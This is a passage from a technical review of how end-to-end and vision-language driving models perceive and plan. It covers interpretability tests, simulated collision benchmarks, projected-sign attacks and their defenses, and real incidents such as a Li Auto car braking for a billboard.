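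Progress fell by about 16%, and Motzkus and Bernhard describe the new behaviour as more conservative. A car that covers less distance has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something, so slower driving could explain part of the improvement. They also don't say what the three features represent. The experiment therefore shows that GTRS uses the features, but not that it had been relying on the wrong objects.

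Motzkus and Bernhard got a clearer result from a simpler test on iPad. When they removed the rear camera image, the features did not change at all, and they found that the camera had no measurable influence on the model's output. A fast car approaching from behind and visible only in the rear camera would therefore not affect iPad's decision to change lanes. They suggest that other models trained on NAVSIM may have the same weakness.

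### Following a removed object through Alpamayo 1

Panda and colleagues also traced what happens inside Alpamayo 1 when they paint an object out of the image. The model has three parts: a vision encoder, a language model with 36 layers, and a *trajectory expert* that turns random noise into a path. At each layer they compared the internal vector for the original image, x, with the vector for the edited image, x′:

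δ = 1 − cos(x, x′)

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, so δ is then zero.

In the vision encoder, δ at the position of the removed object was about −0.0000001. Values this small are typical of rounding errors, and δ can't be negative because a cosine can't exceed 1. Panda's group nevertheless takes the negative sign to mean that the repainted area is more consistent than the original. Taken literally, the result would mean that the encoder's output was the same with and without a bus, and that the language model received the same image information both times. But the language model's internal state changed, so the measurement in the encoder probably missed the relevant change.

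Removing an object hardly changed the language model's vectors in the first 15 layers. After that, the change depended on the object's class. By the last layer, δ at the object's position was about 0.06 for buses, equivalent to a rotation of 20 degrees, and 0.02 for trucks, or 11 degrees. It stayed near zero for cars and bicycles. Removing a bus also changed the tokens for the rest of the image. This could be because the model reinterprets the surroundings, or because a bus covers a large area, so removing it edits more of the image.

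Panda and colleagues treat the last token of the language model as the handoff to the trajectory expert. The change in this token was greatest in layers 20 to 25 and then shrank to a median of 0.0002. They sorted the removals by whether the change at the handoff and the change in the path's error against the recorded drive were above or below their medians.

| Pattern | Change at the handoff | Change in the path's error | Share of removals |
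|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | above median | above median | 33.0% |
| Transparent | below median | below median | 33.1% |
| Decoupled | above median | below median | 16.9% |
| Silent | below median | above median | 16.9% |

Splitting at the median always puts half the cases on each side, so the four groups would appear in any model. If the two changes were unrelated, each group would contain 25%. Going by the actual shares, larger changes at the handoff tend to come with larger changes in error, but the link is weak. The planned path can also change while the error stays the same. If the path moved from one metre left of the recorded path to one metre right, the error would not change, and the removal could count as decoupled or transparent.

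In some silent cases the path moved by up to 1.18 m on average. Panda and colleagues conclude that the object's influence bypasses the token they measured, which is plausible if the trajectory expert also draws on other tokens. Alternatively, the influence could pass through the measured token as a change too small to stand out. For example, if one entry in a vector of 10,000 equal numbers changes sign, δ is only 0.0002, but if the next stage depends mainly on that entry, its output can still change completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* reports a similar effect in the robot-control model GR00T N1.7, where words for directions had large effects but barely changed the internal representation.

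Random variation in the sampled paths is a third possibility, since Panda's group did not measure this background noise.

They also report that the expert amplifies the changes it receives, typically by a factor of about 50 to 100 and by over 1,000 in some silent cases. This factor is the change in the output divided by the change at the handoff. Silent cases have a small change at the handoff by definition, so their factor will tend to be large whatever the cause.

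To test whether the influence passes through the handoff token, a researcher could run the model on the edited image but replace that token with the one from the original image. If the path returned to its original course, the influence passed through the token; otherwise, it took another route.

### When a readout fails

Panda and colleagues also tried to read object classes from Alpamayo 1 with a *logit lens*. This method applies the model's final step, which normally converts the last layer's output into word probabilities, to an internal vector from an earlier layer. If a token for part of a bus encoded its class in the same form as the output, the word "bus" should get a higher probability with the bus in the image than without it.

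The difference was only about 0.00001, and for buses it sometimes had the wrong sign. Panda's group concludes that the image tokens encode the scene's layout and relations, but not object classes.

The failed readout shows that this decoder can't recover the class from earlier layers, but the class may still be present there. The decoder is the model's final step, which converts the last layer's output into the next word, and earlier layers may encode the class in a different direction.

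In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used CARLA to make images that differ in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is present. For each layer of several small vision-language models, they trained a *linear probe*, which uses a weighted sum of the layer's internal numbers to choose between the possible answers. For objects 5 to 20 m away, the probes detected a pedestrian or traffic barrel almost perfectly from the middle-to-late layers of the vision encoder onwards.

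Another test by Theodoridis and colleagues shows why a failed readout is weak evidence that information is missing. The probe had to tell which of a truck's two indicators was flashing. Its accuracy, corrected so that guessing scores zero, was close to zero throughout the vision encoder. At short distances, it then rose from about 10% to 90% within one or two layers of the language model. The language model gets its image information from the encoder, so the encoder must have contained the answer. The probe missed it because they had averaged over all positions in the image, which discards the difference between left and right. When they averaged the two sides separately, accuracy in the encoder reached 85% for one of the models at 5 m.

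Heading was much harder to decode. Probes mostly failed to distinguish pedestrians walking left from those walking right, and for a bicycle, accuracy was near zero at 20 m and beyond. Theodoridis and colleagues included a model trained for driving, and it showed broadly the same pattern. They did not test vehicles facing towards or away from the camera, where headlights might help. But the wrong-way car at 150 m is smaller in the image than the bicycle at 20 m, so there is little reason to expect these models to encode its heading clearly.

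### When decodable information is not used

The models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested sometimes gave the wrong answer even though a probe could decode the right one. The researchers call this a cognitive failure, as opposed to a perceptual failure, in which the probe can't find the information either. Better cameras or image processing won't fix a cognitive failure, such as when a model encodes a pedestrian but answers as if the road were empty.

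To test whether a model uses what a probe has found, Theodoridis and colleagues shifted the model's internal vectors along the probe's direction. In one example, the model then described a truck's right indicator as on instead of its left, and the rest of the description stayed accurate. Shifts along the directions for heading did not have the expected effect. But these experiments changed descriptions, and a driving model could describe a scene correctly without planning accordingly.

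Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a planner in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. Their model combines input from one camera, the ego vehicle's recent motion and a route command into a single vector, then proposes 50 paths. A sparse autoencoder with 384 features recovered the route command from this vector with 98.3% accuracy, but the command was one of the inputs, so this is little evidence that the planner recognises anything in the image.

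In one experiment, a driving model processed 9,000 images, each with every combination of three route commands and two motion histories. Differences between images accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the model's features, and interactions between the image and the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining 67% came from the route command and motion history alone. The image clearly affects the features, but these percentages don't measure its effect on the planned path.

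Next, Gagvani's group edited images to turn green lights red or to add stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. Separately, they strengthened individual features and measured how much the planner braked. If the planner brakes for a red light through these features, the ones that a red light strengthens should also cause braking when strengthened directly.

The two effects had the same direction in 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues describe the alignment as consistently positive but moderate, and acknowledge that some features respond to the image without a clear corresponding effect on braking.

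The planner can respond to a red light. In one scene, it planned a full stop instead of driving on when the light was changed from green to red. The weak match therefore concerns the individual features. Some may encode the light without affecting the plan, and others may cause braking only in combination. Some edits also changed more than intended. In one case, the image editor deleted parked cars while adding a stop sign. Shifting all the features that a red light changes, by the same amounts, in a scene with a green light would test their combined effect. If the planner then stopped, the features would together be enough to make it brake, even if none could do so alone.

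## Simulated driving: objects detected but mishandled

A planner can use what it has detected and still react too late. This can show up in closed-loop simulation, where the vehicle carries out every plan, but not in removal tests or studies of internal features, which usually examine one plan at a time.

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in the CARLA simulator in which a child runs across the road on a stormy night. LEAD, a model with cameras, laser scanners and radar, had the child in view for 1.2 s before impact. It alternated between braking and accelerating, and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. SimLingo, a vision-language-action model with one front camera, had the child in view for 0.65 s and hit the child at 35.9 km/h. If SimLingo was already travelling at that speed when the child appeared, it was about 6.5 m away. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment, it would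 still have hit the child, but at about 11 km/h. Deleting the child from the scene while LEAD was braking would probably have changed its plan, so a removal test could have counted the child as relevant even though LEAD didn't brake for long enough.

Closed-loop driving also exposes steering errors that grow over time. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested driving models on turns at junctions. On NAVSIM's recorded scenes, four models planned 86–95% of turns successfully. When the same models drove through turns in three simulators, they passed only 9–68%, even though the pass rule was more lenient. Across all six released models tested, only about a tenth of the failures were at-fault collisions with other vehicles. A poor closed-loop score is therefore weak evidence that a model mishandles other road users, unless the test sets up an encounter with one.

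### Three encounters with another vehicle

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) sets up such encounters, modelled on European tests of collision avoidance. It uses a neural renderer, trained on nuScenes recordings, to produce camera images from positions the recording vehicle never occupied. At each step of the simulation, the renderer produces the images, the driving model plans a path, a controller converts the path into steering and acceleration, and a simple model of the vehicle's motion calculates its new position.

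The researchers remove all moving road users from the recording and put one vehicle back as the threat. If neither vehicle changed its speed or steering, they would collide after about 4 s. There are three types of scenario:

- **Stationary:** a vehicle stands in the ego lane, at any angle. The ego vehicle can brake or steer around it.
- **Frontal:** an oncoming vehicle has drifted into the ego lane. As with the wrong-way car in the motorway scene, braking is not enough, and the ego vehicle has to steer out of the way.
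- **Side:** a vehicle crosses the ego lane from the side. The ego vehicle can brake, or steer slightly and pass in front.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested VAD and a similar end-to-end model, UniAD. Both also forecast the paths of other road users. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| What controls the vehicle | Stationary | Frontal | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD's network alone | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
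| UniAD with a correction step | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD's network alone | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD with a correction step | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Braking rule with VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

The braking rule keeps a constant speed and brakes when the detector reports an object within 2 m to either side of the ego vehicle's line of travel and within the distance the vehicle drives in 2 s. It avoided nearly all the stationary vehicles, so failed detection can't explain why UniAD and VAD hit most of them.

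The rule failed in every frontal and side run because it uses only an object's present position. A crossing car enters the corridor late, and an oncoming car at the same speed as the ego vehicle is only 1 s from impact when it enters. The rule also can't steer.

The rule still reduced impact speeds in frontal collisions more than UniAD did. A run scores 5 points if there is no collision and 4 · max(0, 1 − v/v₀) otherwise, where v is the impact speed and v₀ is the impact speed if the ego vehicle does nothing. With UniAD's detections, the rule averaged 1.80 points in frontal runs, which corresponds to impact speeds about 45% lower. UniAD's network averaged 0.10 points, of which 0.08 came from the 1.6% of runs without a collision, so it hardly slowed down in the other runs.

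The correction step moves the planned path away from where the model predicts other road users will be. It adds no information about the scene, yet it prevented about 70% of VAD's stationary collisions, a quarter of its frontal ones and nearly 40% of its side ones. VAD's outputs therefore contained information that could have prevented these collisions, but its planner did not use it. The correction is crude, however, and in some UniAD runs it steered the vehicle into the threat.

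### Sorting collisions by what the detector had found

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) used NeuroNCAP to examine two later planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. For each run, it counted the threat as detected if the planner's own detector found it at least half the time (recall of at least 0.5) while it was 5 to 35 m away. The table shows the results for DiffusionDrive.

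| Scenario | Detected, collision | Detected, no collision | Missed, collision | Missed, no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Frontal | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All runs | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

DiffusionDrive had detected the threat in 95.9% of the runs that ended in a collision, and SparseDrive in 95.8%. Seyam and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is planning, not perception.

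DiffusionDrive had detected the threat in 95.9% of its collisions, but it also detected the threat in 93.1% of all runs, so the share among collisions would be close to that even if detection had no effect on the outcome. The 95.9% figure rules out missed vehicles as the main cause of the collisions, but it doesn't show that detection is useless. In frontal runs, DiffusionDrive crashed 56% of the time when it had detected the oncoming vehicle and 79% of the time when it had not.

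DiffusionDrive avoided every stationary vehicle that it had "missed". Its planner may use image features that don't lead to a detection. Or the ego vehicle may have stopped while it was still too far away to detect the stationary vehicle reliably, which would lower the recall for that run.

A planner can also reach a recall of 0.5 when it detects a threat late. If two cars approach each other at 8 m/s each and the planner first detects the other car at 20 m, halfway between 35 and 5 m, it has 1.25 s before impact. Seyam's group therefore varied the recall threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, and the share of collisions with a detected threat fell from 97.8% to 89.3% for DiffusionDrive and from 97.0% to 92.5% for SparseDrive. Both planners also had a recall of 0.84 for threats more than 15 m away, so late detection probably explains only a small part of the collisions.

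### Retraining only the planning stage

Seyam and colleagues then retrained part of each planner's planning stage on 50 artificial scenes per planner, mixed with ordinary driving, and left its perception unchanged. To find situations that a planner handled badly, they copied its planning stage, gave the copy true object positions instead of images, and adjusted another car's steering and acceleration until that car met the ego vehicle's predicted path. They then used a geometric search to find a safe path for the ego vehicle and used that path as the correct answer in training. They discarded a scene if no path stayed 4 m clear of the other car after a reaction delay of 1 s.

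For comparison, they trained the planners on other sets of 50 scenes. The collision rates are averages over the three NeuroNCAP scenarios.

| Additional training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Ego vehicle returns to its path, no threat | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Aggressive vehicles not aimed at any planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
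| Scenes aimed at the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Scenes aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Perception did not change, so the information the retrained planners used to avoid these collisions must already have been in their internal features. This is stronger evidence than the detection counts because it shows that a planning stage can learn to use that information.

The gain was largest in side scenarios. In frontal scenarios, which remained the hardest, DiffusionDrive's score rose from 3.2 to 3.9 out of 5 and SparseDrive's from 3.7 to 4.0. A shortage of head-on training scenes doesn't explain the difficulty well, because DiffusionDrive improved more even though its training scenes included almost no head-on threats, while SparseDrive's did include them.

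### A detected vehicle with the wrong heading or future path

Seyam's group checked whether the detector found the threat, but not the model's estimates of the threat's heading and future path. If a model locates an oncoming car but classifies it as a slow leading car, its planner receives no information that would make it swerve. The failure would then lie in how the model represents the car's context.

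Detectors do make such heading errors. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) placed parked cars at unusual angles in CARLA. HiP-AD, which uses six cameras, and TransFuser++, which combines cameras with a laser scanner, often reported the usual angle for a parked car instead of the actual one. TransFuser++ sometimes avoided the car anyway.

Wrong headings can't explain most of UniAD's frontal collisions in NeuroNCAP. Ljungbergh and colleagues checked where each model predicted the threat would be up to 3 s ahead, and counted a prediction as correct if it overlapped the vehicle or lay within 2 m of it. For oncoming vehicles 15 to 25 m away, UniAD's detections were correct in 97% of cases and its 3 s forecasts in 91%. Reversing the heading of a car moving at 8 m/s would put the 3 s forecast 48 m off, so that forecast would have counted as incorrect.

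Forecasts were worse in other cases. For crossing vehicles at the same distance, UniAD got the present position right in 96% of cases but the position 3 s ahead in only 63%. VAD's figures for oncoming vehicles were 97% and 69%. Wrong forecasts could therefore have contributed to many of these collisions. Seyam and colleagues report no comparable figures for SparseDrive or DiffusionDrive. Their retraining doesn't show whether wrong forecasts contributed, because the new planning stage may have learned to judge the other car's motion better.

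In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe failures where the forecast does seem to be the problem. They change the path of one vehicle in a nuScenes scene so that it drives aggressively, then generate realistic video of the result. In one scene, a car in the right lane is overtaking the ego vehicle. UniAD detects the car but predicts that it will turn right, and doesn't yield. In another, a car cuts in from the left while UniAD predicts that it will stay in its lane.

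Xu and colleagues suggest that cars in the right lane usually turned right in UniAD's training data. A car's lane is useful evidence of where it will go, but UniAD apparently relied on it too heavily here. A researcher could test this explanation by replacing UniAD's forecast with the car's true path and having UniAD plan again. If UniAD then yielded, the forecast caused its original failure to yield.

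Four end-to-end models had collision rates of 0.1–0.3% on the original recordings and 1.0–7.1% across all *Challenger* scenes. Their rates were at most 0.4% on ordinary scenes rendered the same way, so the rendering explains little of the increase. However, the test is open-loop, so it can't show whether the models would have corrected their plans as the other car came closer.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

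The simulator gives PlanT 2.0 the true position of every object in its input, so detection errors don't cause its failures. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) changed one feature of a scene at a time and examined the resulting plan.

| Change to the scene | Planned response | Likely shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Construction site moved to the opposite lane or the roadside | Avoids it as if it were in the ego lane | Construction means changing lane |
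| Cones removed, warning sign left in the lane | Drives on towards the sign | Only cones trigger avoidance |
| Ego vehicle turned by 10–15° while oncoming traffic blocks the way | Speeds up to pass the obstacle | Being at an angle means the road is clear |
| Ego vehicle moved to within 6 m of a parked car that is pulling out | Drives at 36 km/h | A familiar sequence of events replaces the car's actual position |
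| Speed limit raised, pedestrian crossing ahead | Stops closer to the pedestrian | The speed limit stands in for the ego vehicle's speed |

The response to the ego vehicle's angle is a clear case of causal confusion. The expert that PlanT 2.0 copies pulls out to pass an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, and the training data contain only successful drives. In the data, an angled ego vehicle therefore reliably meant that the road was clear. When PlanT 2.0 drives, its own steering creates the angle, so once it has begun to pull out, it tends to continue even if a car is coming.

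The cones have a similar explanation. PlanT 2.0's input includes static objects only from construction scenarios, so the model had little opportunity to learn that such objects can be irrelevant.

These tests used single plans, but *Fail2Drive* confirms the problem with construction sites in closed loop. It has 100 pairs of CARLA routes. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one adds an unfamiliar change. PlanT 2.0 swerved for a construction site that was in an adjacent lane and did not block its path, and for a single mailbox on the centre line. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones from a construction site that did block the lane, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0.

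The table shows the scores of the four strongest learned models on the changed routes, with the difference from their scores on the familiar routes in brackets. The score combines driving quality with the share of routes completed successfully, and the maximum is 100.

| Model | No reaction needed | Steering around an obstacle | Slowing or stopping | Unfamiliar behaviour needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
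| HiP-AD | 82.3 (+4%) | 40.8 (−27%) | 70.9 (−6%) | 42.6 (−47%) |
| SimLingo | 86.8 (−6%) | 45.9 (−32%) | 71.1 (−9%) | 31.2 (−64%) |
| TransFuser++ | 93.7 (−2%) | 40.4 (−31%) | 77.0 (−8%) | 47.2 (−44%) |
| PlanT 2.0 | 82.9 (−14%) | 36.2 (−44%) | 86.6 (−6%) | 36.7 (−60%) |

The models did best on routes where the right response was to drive on. They may have recognised that the objects were irrelevant, but a model that ignored every unfamiliar object would also do well there. The results in the other columns make this second explanation plausible. For example, when a vehicle completely blocked the road, TransFuser++ detected it and still planned to drive at full speed.

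The first column includes routes where an advertisement or bus stop shows a picture of a child or a red light. The high scores suggest that these pictures caused few problems for the three camera-based models, though Gerstenecker and colleagues don't report results for those routes separately.

A picture was more dangerous when it covered a solid obstacle. In one scenario, a wall blocks the road. The wall shows a photograph of a road in four of five cases and is plain brick in the fifth. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo followed the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle pictured there. But the photograph can't be the only cause, because the models also failed at the plain brick wall, and PlanT 2.0 failed even though it doesn't take images as input.

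Another scenario changes only a vehicle's class. In standard CARLA, only emergency vehicles take the ego vehicle's right of way. When an ordinary car did so, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions. Both models seem to have learned to associate this behaviour with emergency vehicles, although the crossing car's motion should have been enough to make them yield.

### Rendered images and scripted opponents

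NeuroNCAP's rendered images are close to real ones, at least along the recorded path. UniAD's detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.490 with the original images and 0.489 with rendered ones, while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. The renderer is less reliable when the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path or comes very close to another vehicle, and both happen during an emergency manoeuvre. A rendering artefact could disturb the planner even if the detector still found the threat.

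*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a vision-language-action model in CARLA scenes with an obstacle. The model's plans ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of cases at familiar sites and 65.0% at new ones. The failure was worse in a closed-loop simulation with an inserted stationary vehicle. To check whether the inserted vehicle's appearance was responsible, the researchers also designed a test in which a lead car already in the recording either stops or drives on.

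The opponents' behavior is less realistic than the images. NeuroNCAP's oncoming vehicle never brakes or steers back into its own lane, as a real driver might. Other tests deliberately give the opponent a dangerous path. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets a model drive through a scene once, then selects a path for another vehicle that is likely to cause a collision on the route the model took. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but the collision rate doesn't measure how often the model would crash on real roads.

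NeuroNCAP also removes every moving vehicle except the threat, so its scenes contain none that the ego vehicle should ignore. A planner that swerved for every approaching car would do well in the frontal scenario. The same limitation applies to the results for the planners that Seyam's group retrained. Their collision rates on ordinary nuScenes recordings stayed about the same, but collision rates don't measure unnecessary swerving or braking. A fairer frontal test would run each scene twice, once with the oncoming car in the ego lane and once with the same car about 3.5 m to the side, in its own lane. A planner that uses the car's position correctly would steer away in the first run and drive on in the second.

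## Tests and incidents on real roads

Researchers who test a production car can put something misleading in front of it and observe its display, warnings and movements, but they usually can't inspect its detections, read its plan or delete an object from its input.

### Projected and printed signs

The Mobileye 630 PRO is a camera that drivers can add to an ordinary car. It warns of likely collisions and displays the traffic signs it recognises, but it can't brake or steer. For *bAdvertisement* (2022), researchers drove a car with this device towards projected signs at about 25 km/h on a closed road. The device accepted signs projected onto a white screen, both in their true colours and in colours that no real sign has. It also accepted signs projected onto the leaves of a tree.

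The researchers then followed a car with a printed lottery advertisement on its back, and the device read two of the winning numbers as speed limits of 30 and 50 km/h. They had altered the advertisement to include the 30, but the 50 was in the original design, so an unaltered advertisement can also cause this error.

The researchers conclude that the device classifies signs by shape, regardless of colour or context. The tests support the slightly weaker claim that the wrong colours and surroundings were not enough to make it reject a sign. It may have accepted the sign on the tree with less confidence, but the researchers give neither confidence values nor the number of runs.

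An earlier study used a Tesla Model X, which acts on what it detects and had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. With its cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h), the car approached a picture of a pedestrian projected onto a closed road, recognised it as a pedestrian and braked to 14 mph (23 km/h). In a second test, an advertisement on a television screen briefly showed a stop sign, and the car stopped. The car could have stopped because the screen was standing in the road, but its display showed a stop sign, so the researchers are probably right that it was responding to the sign in the advertisement. The driving computers in these tests were versions that Tesla introduced in 2017 and 2019, and the results are no guide to how its current cars behave.

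The car braked for a projected pedestrian even though a projection has no body to reflect radar. The researchers explain that such systems rely on the camera so that they don't miss a real pedestrian. This can be sensible. With the penalties from the earlier crossing example, braking is better whenever the chance that the pedestrian is real exceeds 1 in 10,000. If another car is following closely, the penalty for unnecessary braking might be 100 times as large, which raises the threshold to 1 in 100. A car that brakes for a projection may therefore have detected the conflict between its sensors and still braked as its designers intended.

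### Four networks that judge one sign

A better way to tell pictures from real objects would reduce both kinds of error. The researchers who tested the Tesla built one for road signs, called GhostBusters. When a detector reports a sign, four small networks in GhostBusters each receive a different part of the evidence.

| Network | Input | What can expose a projected sign |
|---|---|---|
| Light | brightness of each pixel of the sign | it is brighter than a sign that only reflects light |
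| Surface | the sign in full colour | bricks or leaves are visible through it |
| Depth | movement of the image between frames | the sign and the surface behind it move as one |
| Context | the surroundings, with the sign masked out | no sign would normally be there |

A fifth network combines the internal features of the other four and outputs a single classification, real or fake. The researchers split the evidence among separate networks because a single network might learn to rely on brightness alone and fail when a projection was dim. To train the context network, they masked the centre of many road images and had the network predict whether the masked area had contained a sign.

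GhostBusters detected 99.4% of the projected signs when the threshold was set so that it rejected no real ones. A single network trained for the same task detected 97.6%, missing four times as many. Seven road-sign detectors accepted between 81.2% and 99.7% of the projected signs on their own, but fewer than 1% on average with GhostBusters. The check takes about 1.2 ms per sign.

The measured false-alarm rate was zero, but the true rate could be higher. The test set had 5,108 images, some of them projections. Even if all had been independent images of real signs, zero errors would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,700. At that rate, a car that passes hundreds of signs a day could reject a real stop sign every week or so. The images also came from a moving car, and neighbouring frames can be nearly identical. If such frames ended up in both the training and test sets, the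 results would look better than they should.

GhostBusters would need retraining for the printed car in the motorway scene, and some of its evidence would be weaker. Its recordings come from night drives, when a projection is unusually bright, whereas a printed billboard in daylight reflects light like any other object and has a smooth surface. Depth should be more useful for cars than for signs, because a real road sign is flat, like a picture of one. Context could help if the picture is high above the road, but would help less if it is beside a lay-by where vehicles often park.

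### Comparing an object's class with its motion

In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues describe PercepGuard, a check that detects misclassification attacks without using the image. These attacks make an object detector give a real object the wrong class, such as labelling a car "person". A vehicle behind that car might then brake hard on a motorway.

PercepGuard receives the centre position, height and width of the object's bounding box in each frame. A recurrent network, which processes the frames in order and keeps a summary of the earlier ones, predicts the object's class from these numbers. A person's box is usually tall and narrow and often near the edge of the image, while a car's box is wider and tends to move differently. If the predicted class differs from the detector's, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

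It raised a false alarm for 5% of objects in ordinary recordings from BDD100K, a public driving dataset, and for 8% in simulated scenes from CARLA. The table shows how often it detected attacks on YOLOv3, a detector from 2018.

| Data | Information PercepGuard receives | What the attacker does | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | boxes | changes the class only | 99.6–100% |
| BDD100K | boxes | also tries to avoid detection | 85.7–98.7% |
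| CARLA | boxes and speeds | also tries to avoid detection | 99.4% |
| CARLA | boxes and speeds | also falsifies the speed measurements | 72.7% |

The ego vehicle's speed and the object's speed relative to it help when an attacker has changed the shape of the boxes. For example, if the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and the gap to a "person" ahead stays constant, that person would have to be moving at 30 m/s too.

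Man and colleagues also tested PercepGuard outdoors, with misleading images on a moving vehicle. It detected 43 of 45 attacks (96%). With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

The false alarms are a bigger obstacle to using it on the road. At a rate of 5%, a street with 20 tracked objects would produce one false alarm on average. If one object in 10,000 were under attack, there would be about 500 false alarms for every real attack, and a car that braked for each alarm would be dangerous. Man and colleagues report that five frames are enough for a decision, or 0.17 s at 30 frames per second. But BDD100K's tracking videos have five frames per second, so the five frames in their test covered most of a second. At 30 frames per second, an object would move only a sixth as far between frames, which may be too little for the network to recognise its motion.

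PercepGuard, which was not designed to detect pictures, would probably accept the printed car. The box around a picture on a billboard changes much like the box around a parked car, so the class and the motion agree, even though both come from a picture rather than a real car.

### An advertisement that stopped a car

In the 2024 Li Auto case from the introduction, a Li Auto L9, a large SUV, was driving on the G70 Expressway in Hubei province with its driver assistance switched on. The Chinese newspaper 海峡都市报 reported in *误把广告牌当真车 高速紧急刹车致后车追尾* (2024) that an overhead billboard ahead showed a small Wuling van. The L9 braked suddenly and the car behind hit it. The owner said that two airbags inflated and that he had minor injuries to his hand and face. The police held him fully responsible for the accident.

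Li Auto admitted that its system had mistaken the picture for a real truck parked ahead, according to Wu (2024) in *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China’s Li Auto Says*. Carscoops' *Chinese SUV Duped By Billboard Brakes For Fake Crash, Causes Real Accident* reports that the car was travelling at 77 km/h before it braked and that Li Auto promised to improve the software. The owner reportedly demanded 20,000 yuan in compensation, and the company offered 4,000.

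At 77 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops within 33 m. If the driver behind brakes just as hard but reacts 1.5 s later, the second car needs 32 m more to stop. The cars would collide if the gap between them were shorter than that, even though there was no real obstacle ahead.

Accounts of the car's sensors differ. Carscoops lists a laser scanner, which would make the failure striking because a scanner measures distance directly. The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car* says that cheaper versions of the L9 don't have one. Li Auto told 海峡都市报 that the car was an L9 Pro, which recognises obstacles with cameras and millimetre-wave radar. The company is the best source on its own model, so the accident is poor evidence that a picture can fool a laser scanner.

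The radar was unlikely to correct the camera's mistake. An expert told Wu that millimetre-wave radar is less sensitive to stationary objects, so the lack of a clear echo would be weak evidence against a parked truck. The billboard's frame might also have returned an echo from about the right distance, which would seem to confirm the camera's detection if the radar couldn't measure height well.

Position in the image should have been a better clue. The position formula from the recognition experiments gives no valid distance for a picture above the horizon. A developer of driving systems told 海峡都市报 that checking where an object touches the ground can exclude some false detections. Being above the horizon doesn't prove a detection false, though, because a real van also appears there if the road ahead climbs steeply enough. Li Auto confirmed that recognition failed, but didn't explain how the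 system calculated a distance for the van or why it placed the van in the car's path.

Another Li Auto model, an L7, had made a similar error in May 2023, when it made an emergency stop on an ordinary main road for a billboard showing the sprinter Su Bingtian. The company's cars therefore mistook pictures of both a van and a person for real obstacles, so the fault is unlikely to be specific to one advertisement.

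### Signs and lights without authority

In April 2021, a Tesla Model 3 using Autopilot assistance kept braking on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After several drives, its owner noticed a billboard with a large picture of a stop sign. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* describes a second video in which the car slowed from 35 mph (56 km/h) to a complete stop.

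The repetition makes this case more informative than a single unexplained stop because it rules out a passing animal or a momentary sensor fault. Something else at the same place could still have contributed. Driving past again after the advertisement had changed would have been close to a removal test on a real road.

*bAdvertisement* mentions two other mistakes by Teslas. One car slowed to a stop because it mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign, and another tried to slow down because it mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Mistaking the moon for a traffic light is an extreme error in distance. As a car approaches a traffic light 100 m ahead, the light grows and rises in the image, while the moon stays the same size and in almost the same place.

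A fourth Tesla showed the cargo problem from the introduction. In 2021 a Model 3 followed a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights on a highway at over 80 mph (130 km/h), and the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights coming from the truck. Futurism's *Watch Tesla Autopilot Get Bamboozled by a Truck Hauling Traffic Lights* (2021) treats this as a failure to understand context, but also notes that the car never seemed to brake as if for a red light.

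The stream on the display suggests that the software treated traffic lights as stationary. If it fixed each detected light to a point on the road, the car would soon pass that point, and the next detection would create a new light farther ahead. The software would then have recognised the object correctly but assigned it the wrong position and motion.

The reason the car drove on is less clear. Its planner may have treated the lights as having no authority over traffic, or it may only have detected no red light. The planner may also use different information from the display. Having the car follow a truck carrying a lit red light, preferably on a closed track, would separate the first two explanations.

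### A pickup truck facing backwards

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The tow truck was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The pickup was angled to the right behind it, with part of it in the Waymo cars' lane.

A Waymo car in that lane approached from behind, and its front left corner touched the pickup. The tow truck continued, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, the speeds relative to the pickup were low and nobody was injured.

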